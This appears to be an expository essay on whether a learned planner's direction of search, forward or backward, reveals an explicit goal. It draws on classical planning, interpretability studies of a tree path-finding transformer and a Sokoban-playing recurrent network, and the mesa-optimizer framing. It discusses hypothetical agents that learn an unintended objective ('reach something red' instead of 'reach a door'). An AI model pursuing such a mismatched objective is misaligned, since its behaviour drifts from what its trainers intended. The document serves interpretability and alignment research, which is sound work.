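# What the direction of planning reveals about whether a learned planner has an explicit goal

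## Goals and the two directions of planning

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a desired one before taking the first action. For decades programmers wrote planners by hand and put the goal in the program or its input, where anyone could read or change it. A neural network is a large set of simple numerical units joined by connections, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of those connections (the weights). Some networks have learned through training alone to work out several future steps before choosing one, which makes them learned planners. Their behaviour may serve a goal well without anyone knowing whether anything inside them represents it.

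A planner can use forward expansion, which starts at the current state and works out which states can follow, or backward chaining, which starts at an end state and works out which states could lead to it. Whether a network's direction of planning reveals an explicit goal depends a good deal on what counts as a goal and what counts as holding one. The argument that it does is that a backward chain needs an end state to start from, so a network that plans backward must hold its goal internally, in a form that researchers could read and perhaps overwrite, while a network that plans forward might do without one.

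### Searching forward and searching backward

The terms in this section come from classical planning, the branch of AI that deals with hand-written planners. A state describes the situation at one moment. An action changes the state, and each such change is a transition. A goal test checks whether a state satisfies the goal. In the Linköping University lecture *The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search*, Kvarnström (2018) treats planning as a search for a path from the initial state to any state that passes the test. Often many states pass. For example, if the goal is to have block A on top of block B, the position of block D doesn't matter. A heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal or how good that state is to be in.

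In a small example tree, the root is node 1 and its children are nodes 2 and 3. Node 2 has the leaves 4 and 5, and node 3 has the leaves 6 and 7. Each node is a state, and each action is a step down to a child. The planner starts at node 1 and the target is node 6, so the goal test checks whether the current node is node 6. A heuristic could count the steps left to the target, which is two at node 1, one at node 3, and infinite at node 2, because no downward path runs from 2 to 6.

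A forward planner keeps a list of states that it can reach but has not yet explored. It takes one from the list, applies the goal test, adds the states that can follow, and repeats until a state passes. Without a heuristic, the search is blind, and how soon it finds the goal depends on the order in which it takes states from the list. Depth-first search, left branch first, follows each branch to the bottom before it backs up, so it visits 1, 2, 4, 5, 3, 6, wasting three visits on the left half of the tree. If the target were node 5, the same search would visit 1, 2, 4, 5, because the target affects where the search stops but not the order of its visits. With the step-counting heuristic, the target also affects the order, and the forward search goes straight through 1, 3, 6.

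Backward chaining begins at 6 and searches for a state that leads there. Only 3 leads to 6, and only 1 leads to 3. Since 1 is the current state, the first move is to 3.

The tree flatters backward chaining, because every node below the root has exactly one parent. Kvarnström's counterexample is a drive to the shop: someone who has just arrived could have set out from home, from work or from a restaurant. Goals that many states satisfy add to the trouble, since the planner then has no single end state to begin from. Classical planners therefore chain backward over sets of required facts, a procedure called regression. To regress a goal *g* through an action *a*, the planner removes from *g* whatever *a* brings about and adds whatever *a* needs:

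*g′* = (*g* − effects(*a*)) ∪ preconditions(*a*)

Suppose the goal is to have A on B, B on C, and both C and D on the table, and the last action stacks A on B. Regression removes "A on B" from the goal, keeps the other three facts, and adds the two conditions for stacking, that the robot is holding A and that nothing is on B. Any state that meets these new conditions is one action away from the goal, and the planner can regress them again in the same way.

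A forward search can check that an action is possible but not whether it helps, while a backward search guarantees that an action helps but not that its preconditions can ever be met. Kvarnström considers blind backward search generally better than blind forward search, but both useless without guidance. He calculates that for a tower-building problem with 400 blocks, a blind forward search in order of cost would take more than 10^1620 years, even if every particle in the universe were a processor checking 10^20 states a second. Practical planners therefore rely on heuristics. A heuristic tuned to one target contains information about that target in its numbers, whether or not the planner also stores the target elsewhere.

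### What makes a goal explicit

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats goals as representations with two characteristic properties. Goals control behaviour by steering an agent toward whatever is likely to achieve them, and they combine with other representations, including knowledge about the world. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it will start to stretch without needing a new goal. Psychologists rely on this second property when they make a reward worthless and watch whether an animal still goes after it. Abel and Ho do not offer the two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, and looking inside a network requires a stricter criterion.

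Here, an explicit goal means an internal variable that researchers can decode from the network's activity, that drives the planning, and that researchers can change to make the same machinery pursue another goal. In the tree, this variable would hold the value 6, the network's preference for node 3 would depend on it, and changing it to 4 would send the network to node 2 and then to node 4.

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, Kirsh (1990) tied explicitness to processing, so that information is explicit to the extent that a system can get at it immediately, without further computation. For example, the numeral 5 and the expression "fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but the expression normally has to be calculated. On this view explicitness comes in degrees and depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of 5 doesn't need to calculate the root.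 *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) keeps the continuous scale but restores a requirement on structure that Kirsh had set aside.

For networks, researchers usually take "immediately" to mean "by a linear readout". A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as the number of the target node, from a network's activations, the values its units take on a given input. If the probe performs well, the usual interpretation, set out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that the network has learned information relevant to that property. The probe must be simple because a sufficiently powerful one could compute the answer to a planning problem from the raw description of the tree, and its success would reveal nothing about the network's own planning. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Use and usability* that the signals leaving the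 retina already contain the identity of the object in view, though only a complicated decoder could extract it.

Decoding alone also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. A rat's brain might carry a readable record of the texture of a maze's walls that has no effect on the route the rat takes. Baker and colleagues stress that a decoding analysis measures only whether information is available in a given format, not whether it affects behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same distinction, and holds that probing addresses only one of the three criteria that mainstream philosophical theories set for a representation. To test the other two, researchers have to intervene on the network. In activation patching, they replace part of a network's activations on one input with the activations from another, to see whether that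 part affects the output. For example, a network that is planning for node 6 might receive activations from a run with target 4. If its first move changes from 3 to 2, the patched part influences the plan.

Replaceability is a stricter criterion than influence. The closest criterion in the philosophical literature is misrepresentation, which the philosopher Jacqueline Harding lists with information and use as the marks of a representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns it into a test in which researchers patch in activity from an input that has some property and check whether the model becomes predictably more likely to mistake the present input for one with that property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that misrepresentation does not belong among the criteria, because representation and misrepresentation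 alone explain neither success nor failure. The dispute matters less for goals, because whether researchers can redirect the planner is of interest in itself. To count as replacing the goal, the intervention has to produce a competent plan for node 4. A patch that only stops the network from reaching node 6 has damaged the plan, and changing the first move is not enough if the network then wanders at node 2.

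The variable can be a single unit or a direction in the joint activity of many units, as long as it meets the three conditions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that the parts of a network that carry content are generally not individual neurons or even sets of neurons, and may appear only after a change of coordinates, such as a rotation of the whole pattern of activity.

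A goal is implicit when behaviour serves it but no separate internal variable represents it, because its effects are spread through the weights. A network could learn to turn right at node 1 and left at node 3, and it would reach node 6 every time without any variable that stores "6". Daniel Dennett's example is a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early, though no line of its code expresses that aim. Calculus programs show the difference more clearly. One accepts any function and returns its derivative, while another only computes 2*x*, the derivative of *x*², and has no input for a different function.

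A thought experiment from Abel and Ho shows why the difference matters in practice. In one situation, a rat's goal includes a big cheese and a small blue one. In another, it includes the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals before planning yields a route that collects all three. An explicit goal makes this possible, while someone who can edit only a network's habits is limited to operations like averaging the routes.

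Their distinction between the form of a goal and its meaning also matters for probing. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to much the same behavior but give planning different starting points. In the tree, "reach node 6" and "go right, then left" pick out the same path, but if the labels of nodes 6 and 7 are swapped, they pick out different paths. A researcher who decodes the target from a single fixed tree therefore cannot tell which of the two goals the network represents.

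### The target and the standing objective

"Goal" also covers two things that need separate names. The target is the end state of a particular problem, such as node 6 here or a square on a board elsewhere. The standing objective is the fixed rule that determines what counts as a target in each problem. For a network that receives trees with one node marked, the target changes with each tree, while the standing objective remains something like "reach the marked node".

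*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the agent could have acquired the standing objective "reach a door" or "reach something red", and only a maze with blue doors and other red objects would distinguish the two. Suppose that a probe can read the location the agent is heading for from its activity in a training maze, and that patching in a different location sends the agent there. That location is the agent's target, and it is explicit by all three conditions. But the target is the same under both objectives, so the researcher still doesn't know whether the agent wants doors or red things, or whether any variable inside it determines which.

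Evidence about targets is much easier to get than evidence about the standing objective, because a probe needs variation to learn from. Targets vary from input to input, but the standing objective is usually constant throughout training and so may give a probe no variation to learn from. Although the inference is easy to make, decoding a target doesn't reliably show that a network "has a goal".

### Why the direction of planning might matter

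The interest in explicit goals comes largely from AI safety research, particularly the work of Hubinger and colleagues. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This definition depends on the system's internal process, not its outward results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search and has no objective; its designer did the optimizing. A trained network could be like the bottle cap, a set of tuned responses, or it could itself be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

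Training selects a network for good results on the training problems, and more than one objective can produce those results. Some researchers argue that if the network computes its actions from an objective it has learned, called a mesa-objective, its behaviour in unfamiliar circumstances should follow that objective more robustly than the one its trainers intended. For example, an agent that learned to seek "red" instead of the intended goal would go competently to the wrong place. Finding the mesa-objective would therefore be useful, and if researchers could overwrite it, they might even be able to align the system.

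The definition's weakness is that it gives no test for whether an objective is "explicitly represented". Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to establish whether a given model is an optimizer without a general and precise definition of one, and with the limited tools for inspecting networks available in 2019. Some readers have also objected that the definition is too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues count humans as optimizers, but presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective function that people then maximize. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a looser definition, under which a system plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. These goals can be represented in a separate learned model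 of reward or in implicit representations that play a similar role. This definition covers more systems, but it does not distinguish goals that researchers could replace from goals that they could not.

If it is hard to test directly whether a learned planner has an explicit goal, the direction of planning might serve as a clue. The hypothesis is that a planner that chains backward has an explicit goal, while a planner that expands forward can lack one. This hypothesis comes from how the two algorithms work, and it has to be checked against experiments that were mostly designed to answer other questions. Direction and replaceability could in principle combine in four ways, shown here for the seven-node tree.

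| | Replaceable goal | Fixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Backward chaining** | Chains back from whatever node the goal variable holds: 6, 3, 1, or 4, 2, 1 after a change | Chains back from node 6 every time, because the weights supply it |
| **Forward expansion** | Expands from node 1 and compares each node with a stored target; changing the target changes where the search stops | Expands from node 1 and ranks nodes by learned scores that suit only node 6 |

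If direction reliably showed whether a planner has an explicit goal, learned planners would cluster in the top left and the bottom right. Hand-written planners do not follow this pattern, since textbook forward search takes the goal as an input and belongs in the bottom left. PlaNet, a partly learned system that Ngo and colleagues use to illustrate their definition, belongs there too. It generates many possible action sequences, uses one learned model to predict where each would lead, and uses another to add up the expected reward. Its engineers made the reward model a separate component, so someone could in principle replace it without changing the predictions. A forward planner can therefore have an explicit goal if its designer keeps the goal separate from the rest of the planner. It is uncertain whether training alone produces this separation, and whether it ever produces a backward planner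 whose end point cannot be changed.

The same network can also belong in two cells at once. If it reads the marked node from its input and chains backward from it, it belongs in the top left cell when classified by its target. If its weights fix the rule that the marked node is the place to reach, it also belongs in the top right cell when classified by its standing objective.

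## Why backward chaining needs a goal to start from

The idea that a backward planner must have an explicit goal comes from the form of the computation. Let Pre(*S*) stand for the states from which a single action leads to some state in *S*. A backward planner with the goal *g* computes Pre(*g*), then Pre(Pre(*g*)), and so on until the current state appears in the result. Four premises lead from this procedure to a goal inside the network:

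1. The first step applies Pre to *g*, so some part of the network's activity must carry *g* before that step can happen.
2. Every later step applies Pre to the result of the step before it, so the whole chain depends on *g*.
3. Pre depends only on which states lead to which, so the same operation serves for every goal.
4. The planner's first move is the state next to the current one in the chain, so the chain determines what the planner does.

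If all four hold, the part that carries *g* drives the plan, and replacing *g* with a different state makes the same machinery plan for that state. Those are two of the three conditions for an explicit goal. The remaining condition, that researchers can decode the variable, doesn't strictly follow, because a network might encode *g* in a way that is hard to read. But the step that computes Pre(*g*) has to use *g* without first working it out, which comes close to Kirsh's criterion of immediate access.

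In the seven-node tree, the chain for target 6 is 6, 3, 1, so the first move is to node 3. If the target changes to 5, the chain becomes 5, 2, 1 and the first move is to node 2, even though the edges, the operation and the stopping node are the same. With target 7, the chain is 7, 3, 1 and the first move is still to node 3, because 6 and 7 have the same parent. To change the first move, a researcher therefore has to pick a new target from the other half of the tree.

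The argument doesn't show where *g* comes from. The network might copy it from the input, or the weights might supply the same *g* every time, in which case there may be no convenient place to substitute a different one. A bigger weakness is that the argument depends on the assumption that the state a chain starts from is the planner's goal.

### A transformer that climbs the tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and then worked out how it does so. A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of tokens, here mostly node numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a set of activations for every position in the sequence. Components called attention heads copy information only from earlier positions to later ones. This transformer has six layers, with one attention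 head in each, and 1.2 million parameters.

Each problem is a binary tree with 16 nodes, and one of its leaves is the target. The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges in shuffled order, each with the parent before the child, and ends with the target and the root. The network must then output the path from the root to the target, one node at a time. For the seven-node tree, the prompt would contain six pairs such as 3→6 and 1→2, then the target 6, then the root 1, and the correct output would be 3, 6. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on 150,000 random trees, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and report that it produced the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had not seen.

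The first move is the hard part because the network has to produce it before writing down any intermediate steps, so it must work out the route in a single pass through its layers. Going up a tree is easy because each node has only one parent, but going down requires choosing between children, and the right choice depends on what lies further below. The shortest way to find the path down is therefore to find the path up and reverse it. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) uses the same observation to prove that transformers can learn this task.

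For each edge in the list, the attention head in the first layer copies the parent's identity to the child's position, so that for 3→6 the position holding 6 also carries 3. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which they scored by F1, where 1 is perfect. At the children's positions, the score for decoding the whole edge rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the parents' positions it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected when a parent comes before its child in the list and information cannot flow backward.

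The same head also copies the target to the position of the current node, where the network will compute its next move. A probe for the target at that position scored 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. The low score before the layer shows that the probe could not compute the target on its own.

The later layers climb the tree using what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node that the previous layer left at the current position, finds the edge in which that node is the child, and copies the parent into that position. In the seven-node tree with target 6, the head in layer 2 would write 3 and the head in layer 3 would write 1. Since 1 is the current node, the chain is complete, and the move is 3, the node written just before it. Each deduction head applies Pre once, so the five layers after the first can cover at most five edges. If the root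 is four edges from the target, the head in the sixth layer doesn't climb any further.

Probes can't establish that the network uses any of this, so Brinkmann and colleagues turned to causal scrubbing, a kind of activation patching in which the replacement should make no difference if the researchers have understood the network correctly. On their account, the head in layer *ℓ* writes the node *ℓ* − 1 edges above the target. Its output should therefore be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node at that height. In the seven-node tree, for example, the layer-2 head should write the same thing for target 6 as for target 7, since node 3 is the parent of both. They swapped the outputs of each head between matching trees and calculated how much of the network's performance survived:

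*L*<sub>CS</sub> = (*L*<sub>scrubbed</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>) / (*L*<sub>model</sub> − *L*<sub>random</sub>)

Here *L* is the prediction error of the scrubbed network, of a model that gives every token an equal score, or of the original network. A value of 1 means the swap did no harm. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 1 for every head. On longer paths, the first four layers still fitted the account, but swapping the outputs of the last two layers made the network make wrong predictions with high confidence.

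This is good evidence that the network computes the chain in the order the argument describes. The evidence is most direct for the first two layers, where Brinkmann and colleagues also found the mechanism in the weights. Other components made the same analysis intractable in later layers, so the evidence there comes mainly from causal scrubbing.

### Changing only the target

Causal scrubbing cannot show that the target is replaceable, because it swaps activations that should mean the same thing. In the first layer, it swaps activations between trees with the same target. None of the experiments that Brinkmann and colleagues report, including those in the appendices, overwrites only the copied target. Their accuracy figure shows that the model can reach many targets with the same weights when the prompt names them. It doesn't show whether changing the internal copy would have the same effect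 as changing the target in the prompt.

An earlier hackathon project came closer. In *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) trained a similar transformer, also with six layers and one head per layer, and ran it twice on the same tree with different targets. They patched activations from one run into the other and measured the network's preference at the first node where the two paths split.

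Patching the target's own position had a large effect before the first layer but little effect after it, because by then the head had already copied the target elsewhere. Patching the current node's position also had a very large effect. Sheshadri and colleagues think this was probably because it interfered with the chain while the network was computing it.

The patch to the target's own position is weaker evidence than it seems because the two prompts differ only in the target, so replacing it before the first layer amounts to editing the prompt. The patch at the current node is more informative. The tree and the current node are the same in both runs, so any difference at that position just after the first layer comes from the target. However, Sheshadri and colleagues measured the preference at only one branch and did not report whether the network completed a path to the new target.

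The circuit suggests that a single patch would not be enough to redirect the network to a new target, because the first-layer head copies the target from the prompt again at every new position in the path. If a researcher changed the copy at node 1 from 6 to 5, the network should move to node 2. But at node 2 the head would copy 6 again, and the chain 6, 3, 1 doesn't pass through node 2, so the network would be stuck in the wrong half of the tree. To redirect it, the researcher would have to patch the copy at every position in the path or change the target before the network copies it. Neither group reports a test of this prediction.

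Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a second transformer on graphs in which every node can reach every other, usually by several routes. A node in these graphs can have more than one predecessor, so the network has to keep track of several paths at once. Its early attention patterns were much like those of the network trained on trees, with one head copying the target, the next layer attending to edges one step before it, and the next to edges two steps before. This suggests the mechanism doesn't depend on each node having a single parent, but attention patterns alone are weak evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues present the similarity as preliminary. The second network also had heads that seemed to look ahead along the edges, which they did not find in the network trained on trees.

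### A replication and three corrections

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, repeated the tree experiment using the released code and data, and found three things to correct. One was that the code scored accuracy token by token, although Brinkmann and colleagues describe their 99.7% as the share of complete paths that were exactly right. Token scoring counts a ten-node path with one wrong node as 90% correct instead of as a failure, so the original figure may be somewhat too high. This makes little difference, because Maltoni and Ferrara scored whole sequences and still reached 99.9%.

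Maltoni and Ferrara also found a bias in how the code generated trees. It built the path to the target first and then attached the remaining nodes in numerical order. Every child of an off-path parent therefore had a higher number than its parent, and a network could use the numbering to guess which branches were false. Finally, the original network had used different tokens for a node as a parent and as a child, which turned out to be unnecessary. They report that their network still used backward chaining after they fixed all three issues.

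The numbering bias did matter in another experiment, where networks only had to say whether the root was connected to the target. These networks were right 80–90% of the time with the bias but only 50–60% without it, which is not much better than guessing. Six layers are enough to run the backward chain, which would have solved many of these problems, but training on yes-or-no answers didn't produce it. A high score on a planning task is therefore poor evidence of forward or backward planning unless researchers have ruled out such shortcuts.

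Training on complete paths seems to work because it includes easy cases. The last node of a path is the target or one step from it, while the first may be fifteen steps away. Maltoni and Ferrara found that after one pass through the training data, the network was already much better at nodes near the target, and it then gradually improved at more distant ones.

Depth was also necessary. A two-layer network without the intermediate processing components reached only 54% accuracy on paths from root to leaf. When Maltoni and Ferrara had the same network produce the path from leaf to root, it reached 99.7% after two passes through the data. In that version, the network writes out the backward chain one node at a time, so each step only requires finding the parent of the node it has just written. It therefore needs the target only for the first step, as premise 2 implies.

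The replication strengthens the case that this task produces backward chaining, but it adds little evidence about whether the target can be replaced, because Maltoni and Ferrara inspected attention patterns and decoded activations without intervening on them.

### Chains that start from other nodes

Five deduction heads can cover a path of at most five edges, but paths in these trees can have up to fifteen. The network handles many of the longer paths by running several backward chains at once. It runs the extra chains at positions in the prompt that hold no information it still uses, such as commas, or parents whose identity it has already copied to their children. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. At each one, the network copies in a node from the tree and chains backward from it, just as it chains backward from the target at the current position.

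In the last layers, the network merges these fragments. If the route runs from A through E, B and C to the target G, the current position might hold the chain G, C, B and a register token might hold B, E, A. The two overlap at B and together give the whole route. A probe for the fragments at the register tokens had an F1 score of about 0.93. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these tokens with those from another tree, predictions did not change for targets up to four edges away, changed very little at five, and changed significantly beyond that. The fragments thus influence the network's moves when the main chain is too short.

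The starting nodes of these fragments do not depend on the target, because register tokens come before the target in the prompt and information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers*, the researchers' own summary, describes the starting nodes as random, but the appendix to the original work shows that each register position tended to pick the same node across 1,000 trees. Position 36, for instance, usually started from node 6, except when that node had not yet appeared in the list or was a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues could partly predict these choices by multiplying the network's representation of each position by the attention weights of the first layer, so the starting node is largely determined by the learned weights.

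The backward chain at position 36 starts from node 6, but node 6 is not the network's goal. The network computes how to reach node 6 in case this helps it reach whichever target appears later in the prompt, so the chain is closer to knowledge of the tree than to a plan. A researcher who examined only this position could mistake node 6 for the goal, because a probe could probably decode it and, on long paths, the chain affects what the network does.

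Brinkmann and colleagues call these starting nodes subgoals, which makes the mistake easier to make. An agent normally pursues a subgoal because it leads to a further goal, but this network selects the nodes before it has any target. Premise 1 is still true, because each chain has a starting node and something in the network carries it. But backward chaining alone does not identify a goal. Researchers also have to show that changing the starting node changes where the network ends up, and in this network only the chain at the current position is a serious candidate for having that effect.

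### A fallback that uses no target

When even the merged chains don't reach far enough, the network relies on a simple heuristic. It favours children of the current node that have children of their own, on the assumption that a leaf is probably a dead end. Brinkmann and colleagues traced this to the attention heads in the last two layers. These heads take in every edge except those that leave the current node, and their output makes three changes to the scores of possible next moves:

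- each edge lowers the score of its child;
- each edge raises the score of its parent;
- each node already on the path lowers its own score.

A leaf elsewhere in the tree is penalized for being a child and gets no boost, because it is never a parent. A node in the middle of the tree is both, so the penalty and the boost roughly cancel. The heads ignore the edges leading to the current node's children, so these children are not penalized, and any that are also parents get a net boost.

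The heuristic doesn't use the target. At node 1 of the seven-node tree, it raises nodes 2 and 3 equally, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. If nodes 4 and 5 were missing, node 2 would be a leaf and the heuristic would favour node 3, which would be right for targets 6 and 7 but wrong if the target were node 2.

The heuristic works well mainly because of the trees' size. A 12-edge path uses 13 of the 16 nodes, leaving three for side branches. Many of these branches will be single leaves, so avoiding leaves is usually enough to stay on the path. Probes could not decode the current node's children after layer four, but reached an F1 score of 0.98 after layer six. In another causal-scrubbing experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the contributions that the last two heads receive from the edge list and the register tokens intact, and recovered most of the network's performance on paths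 of all lengths.

The two accounts of this mechanism differ slightly. *Finding backward chaining circuits in transformers* describes the heads as suppressing leaves other than the target, which would mean that the heuristic uses the target to some extent. The original paper describes the heads as suppressing leaves in general, and the three changes to the scores contain no exception for the target. The difference could matter only when the target is a child of the current node, and in that case the backward chain is one step long and already gives the right answer.

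It is hard to assign the network a single direction of planning. It chains backward near the target, but farther away its moves depend partly on chains that start from arbitrary nodes and partly on a one-step look forward. A correct move on a long path is therefore weak evidence that the network used its target, because those other methods would often have produced the same move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that also mixes directions, chaining backward from the target squares and forward from the boxes.

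### The target comes from the prompt

For short paths, there is strong evidence that the network has an explicit target. Probes decode the target perfectly, the chain starts from it, and patching at the current position changes the move, although nobody has shown that patching in a target produces a complete path to it. The prompt specifies the target, so the network does not choose it, and the first-layer head copies it to where the other heads can use it. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) propose that large language models writing code also re-read their goal from the prompt. They found that changing what certain attention heads read there could redirect a model to a different subtask.

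The safety worry about unintended objectives concerns a network's standing objective and has little to do with a target given in the prompt. This network's standing objective is roughly "produce the path to the marked node", which was the same for every tree in training.

The closest thing to it that Brinkmann and colleagues found is a fixed pattern in the weights of the first attention head. From the target's position onward, this head attends to position 45, where the prompt always puts the target. The node number there becomes the start of the chain. A researcher can change the target from node 6 to node 5 by editing that position, but no one has found a variable they could change to make the network avoid the target or go to the highest-numbered leaf instead. Those changes would presumably require retraining or editing the weights.

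The training problems don't fully determine the objective either. Every target was a leaf, so the network could have learned to find the path to any marked node or only to a marked leaf. These objectives are equivalent on every training tree, much as "reach a door" and "reach something red" are in the maze of Hubinger and colleagues. Testing the network on a prompt that marks a node in the middle of the tree could distinguish them, but decoding the target from ordinary prompts could not.

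The network might not even qualify as an optimizer in their sense, because the main circuit follows parents upward along the only route and never has to compare two complete plans. If so, a network can have an explicit target, and use it as the argument from Pre(*g*) requires, without having the kind of learned objective that got safety researchers interested in explicit goals.

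## Backward chaining toward an objective fixed in the weights

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their transformer on complete answers, so its training data already contained good paths. A network trained by reinforcement learning gets only a reward for how well it does, so it could more easily acquire an objective of its own. The most closely studied network of this kind that also chains backward plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target square. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

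The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). It processes the grid with convolutions, which apply the same small table of weights, called a kernel, at every square. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The network runs the three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and four targets. The reward was 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every move. Nobody programmed the network to plan or gave it a model of what its moves would do.

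### A plan stored square by square

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of the same trained network by several of the same researchers at FAR.AI, examined all 96 channels and found that many store the plan in a form that a person can read without a probe. In a box-right channel, for example, a high activation at a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Other channels represent pushes in the other directions and the agent's own steps.

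Suppose a box stands on square 2 of a straight corridor and the target is square 6. The solution is to push the box right four times, off squares 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the box-right channel is active at those four squares in the finished plan.

The researchers counted 59 path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. The other 37 channels include eight that extract the next move, eight "entity" channels that mostly mark target squares, and 21 that the researchers couldn't interpret. To check this classification, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute those channels from the latest observation. Erasing the path channels' memory lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other channels' memory lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of a random 37 path channels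 still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the gap.

These figures show where the network keeps its plan, but they provide little evidence about how much it needs to represent its targets. The path channels hold information computed over several moves, which takes time to rebuild. The entity channels mostly hold information visible in the grid. If their memory is erased, the next observation of the grid restores it, so one would expect a small drop even if the targets were essential.

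### Chains from both ends

The plan begins with the encoder, the part of the network that processes the image of the level. The encoder contains no nonlinear steps, so the researchers could multiply its layers together and get a single 9 × 9 kernel from the image to each of the gates that control a channel. For the gate that controls a channel's output, this gives

*o* = tanh(*A* ∗ *x* + *b* + other terms)

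where *x* is the image, *A* is the combined kernel, ∗ is convolution and *b* is a constant. The other terms come from the network's own earlier activations. In the image, a red pixel marks a target. The kernels for the box channels respond to red by activating squares on the side from which a box would arrive. They respond to a box by activating squares in the direction it would leave. In the corridor, the box-right channel therefore starts with activity near square 5, because of the target, and near square 2, because of the box.

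Plan extension kernels then lengthen these segments. A forward kernel copies activity from square 2 to square 3, and a backward kernel copies it from square 5 to square 4, since a box pushed right from 4 arrives at 5. The backward kernel is a version of Pre for pushes in one direction. It depends only on how boxes move, not on where the target is, as the argument for an explicit goal requires. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. Their weights are smaller, so paths tend to run straight until something blocks them.

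Each kernel moves activity about one square at a time, and the chains grow until they meet. Negative signals from the encoder and the channels that mark targets stop a chain from running past its target. Walls also produce negative values, which travel back along a dead-end path and erase it. In one large level, the chain from the target went up, turned, and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back to the last junction, and the chain then took the other branch and met the chain from the box. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

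If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, and the strongest suppresses the others. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. At first both were active, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The inhibition applies only to channels for the next ten or so moves, so plans for later moves can stay in other channels without competing.

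The researchers found extension kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points, and found the inhibition between directions in most of them. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all five networks have the same architecture and play the same game.

### Backward planning in altered levels

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give examples of the backward chain growing during play in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained their own DRC and used linear probes to decode, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They drew these predictions on the board after each pass through the layers. In five levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, part of the route grew backward from a target until it reached a box. In one, the chain from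 the lower-right target reached the lower-right box in five passes. In other levels, routes grew forward from the boxes, and often several grew at once.

Bush and colleagues present these selected examples as qualitative evidence. They also ran a more quantitative test, using levels where a corridor has a box and a target at its far end. Another target sits at the entrance, with a box right next to it. Pushing this box onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The longer the corridor, the more time the agent needed before its first move. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no extra steps with a corridor of length 2 and three extra steps with one of length 14. The probes showed that this was because the agent's planned path grew backward from the far end of the corridor, and the agent stopped planning to push the nearer box onto its target only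 when the path reached the entrance.

That path, however, started from the far box rather than from a target. Reaching the box is a subgoal, because the agent has to get there before it can push the box. This starting point serves the agent's purpose, unlike the arbitrary nodes from which the tree-climbing transformer started its extra chains, but it isn't the agent's final goal.

Bush and colleagues also tested the network on levels altered in ways it had not seen in training. In levels with five or six boxes and as many targets, the network still formed routes connecting them. The same kernels run at every square, so a fifth target can start a fifth chain without an additional mechanism. The network even formed plans in levels with the agent removed, where no plan could earn a reward, though in some of these levels it later seemed to lose the plans.

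The extra targets show that the input can freely set both the number and position of targets. They did not change the standing objective, because each was another square of the same familiar type. The levels without an agent suggest that the network starts planning whenever the image contains boxes and targets, even if planning could achieve nothing. This is easier to explain if the rule "connect boxes to targets" is built into the network's response to an image than if the network uses a separate objective and works out what would satisfy it.

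### Edits to the plan and edits to the target

The successful edits in these studies all change the route. None of the studies reports adding, moving or removing a target inside the network while the image stays the same.

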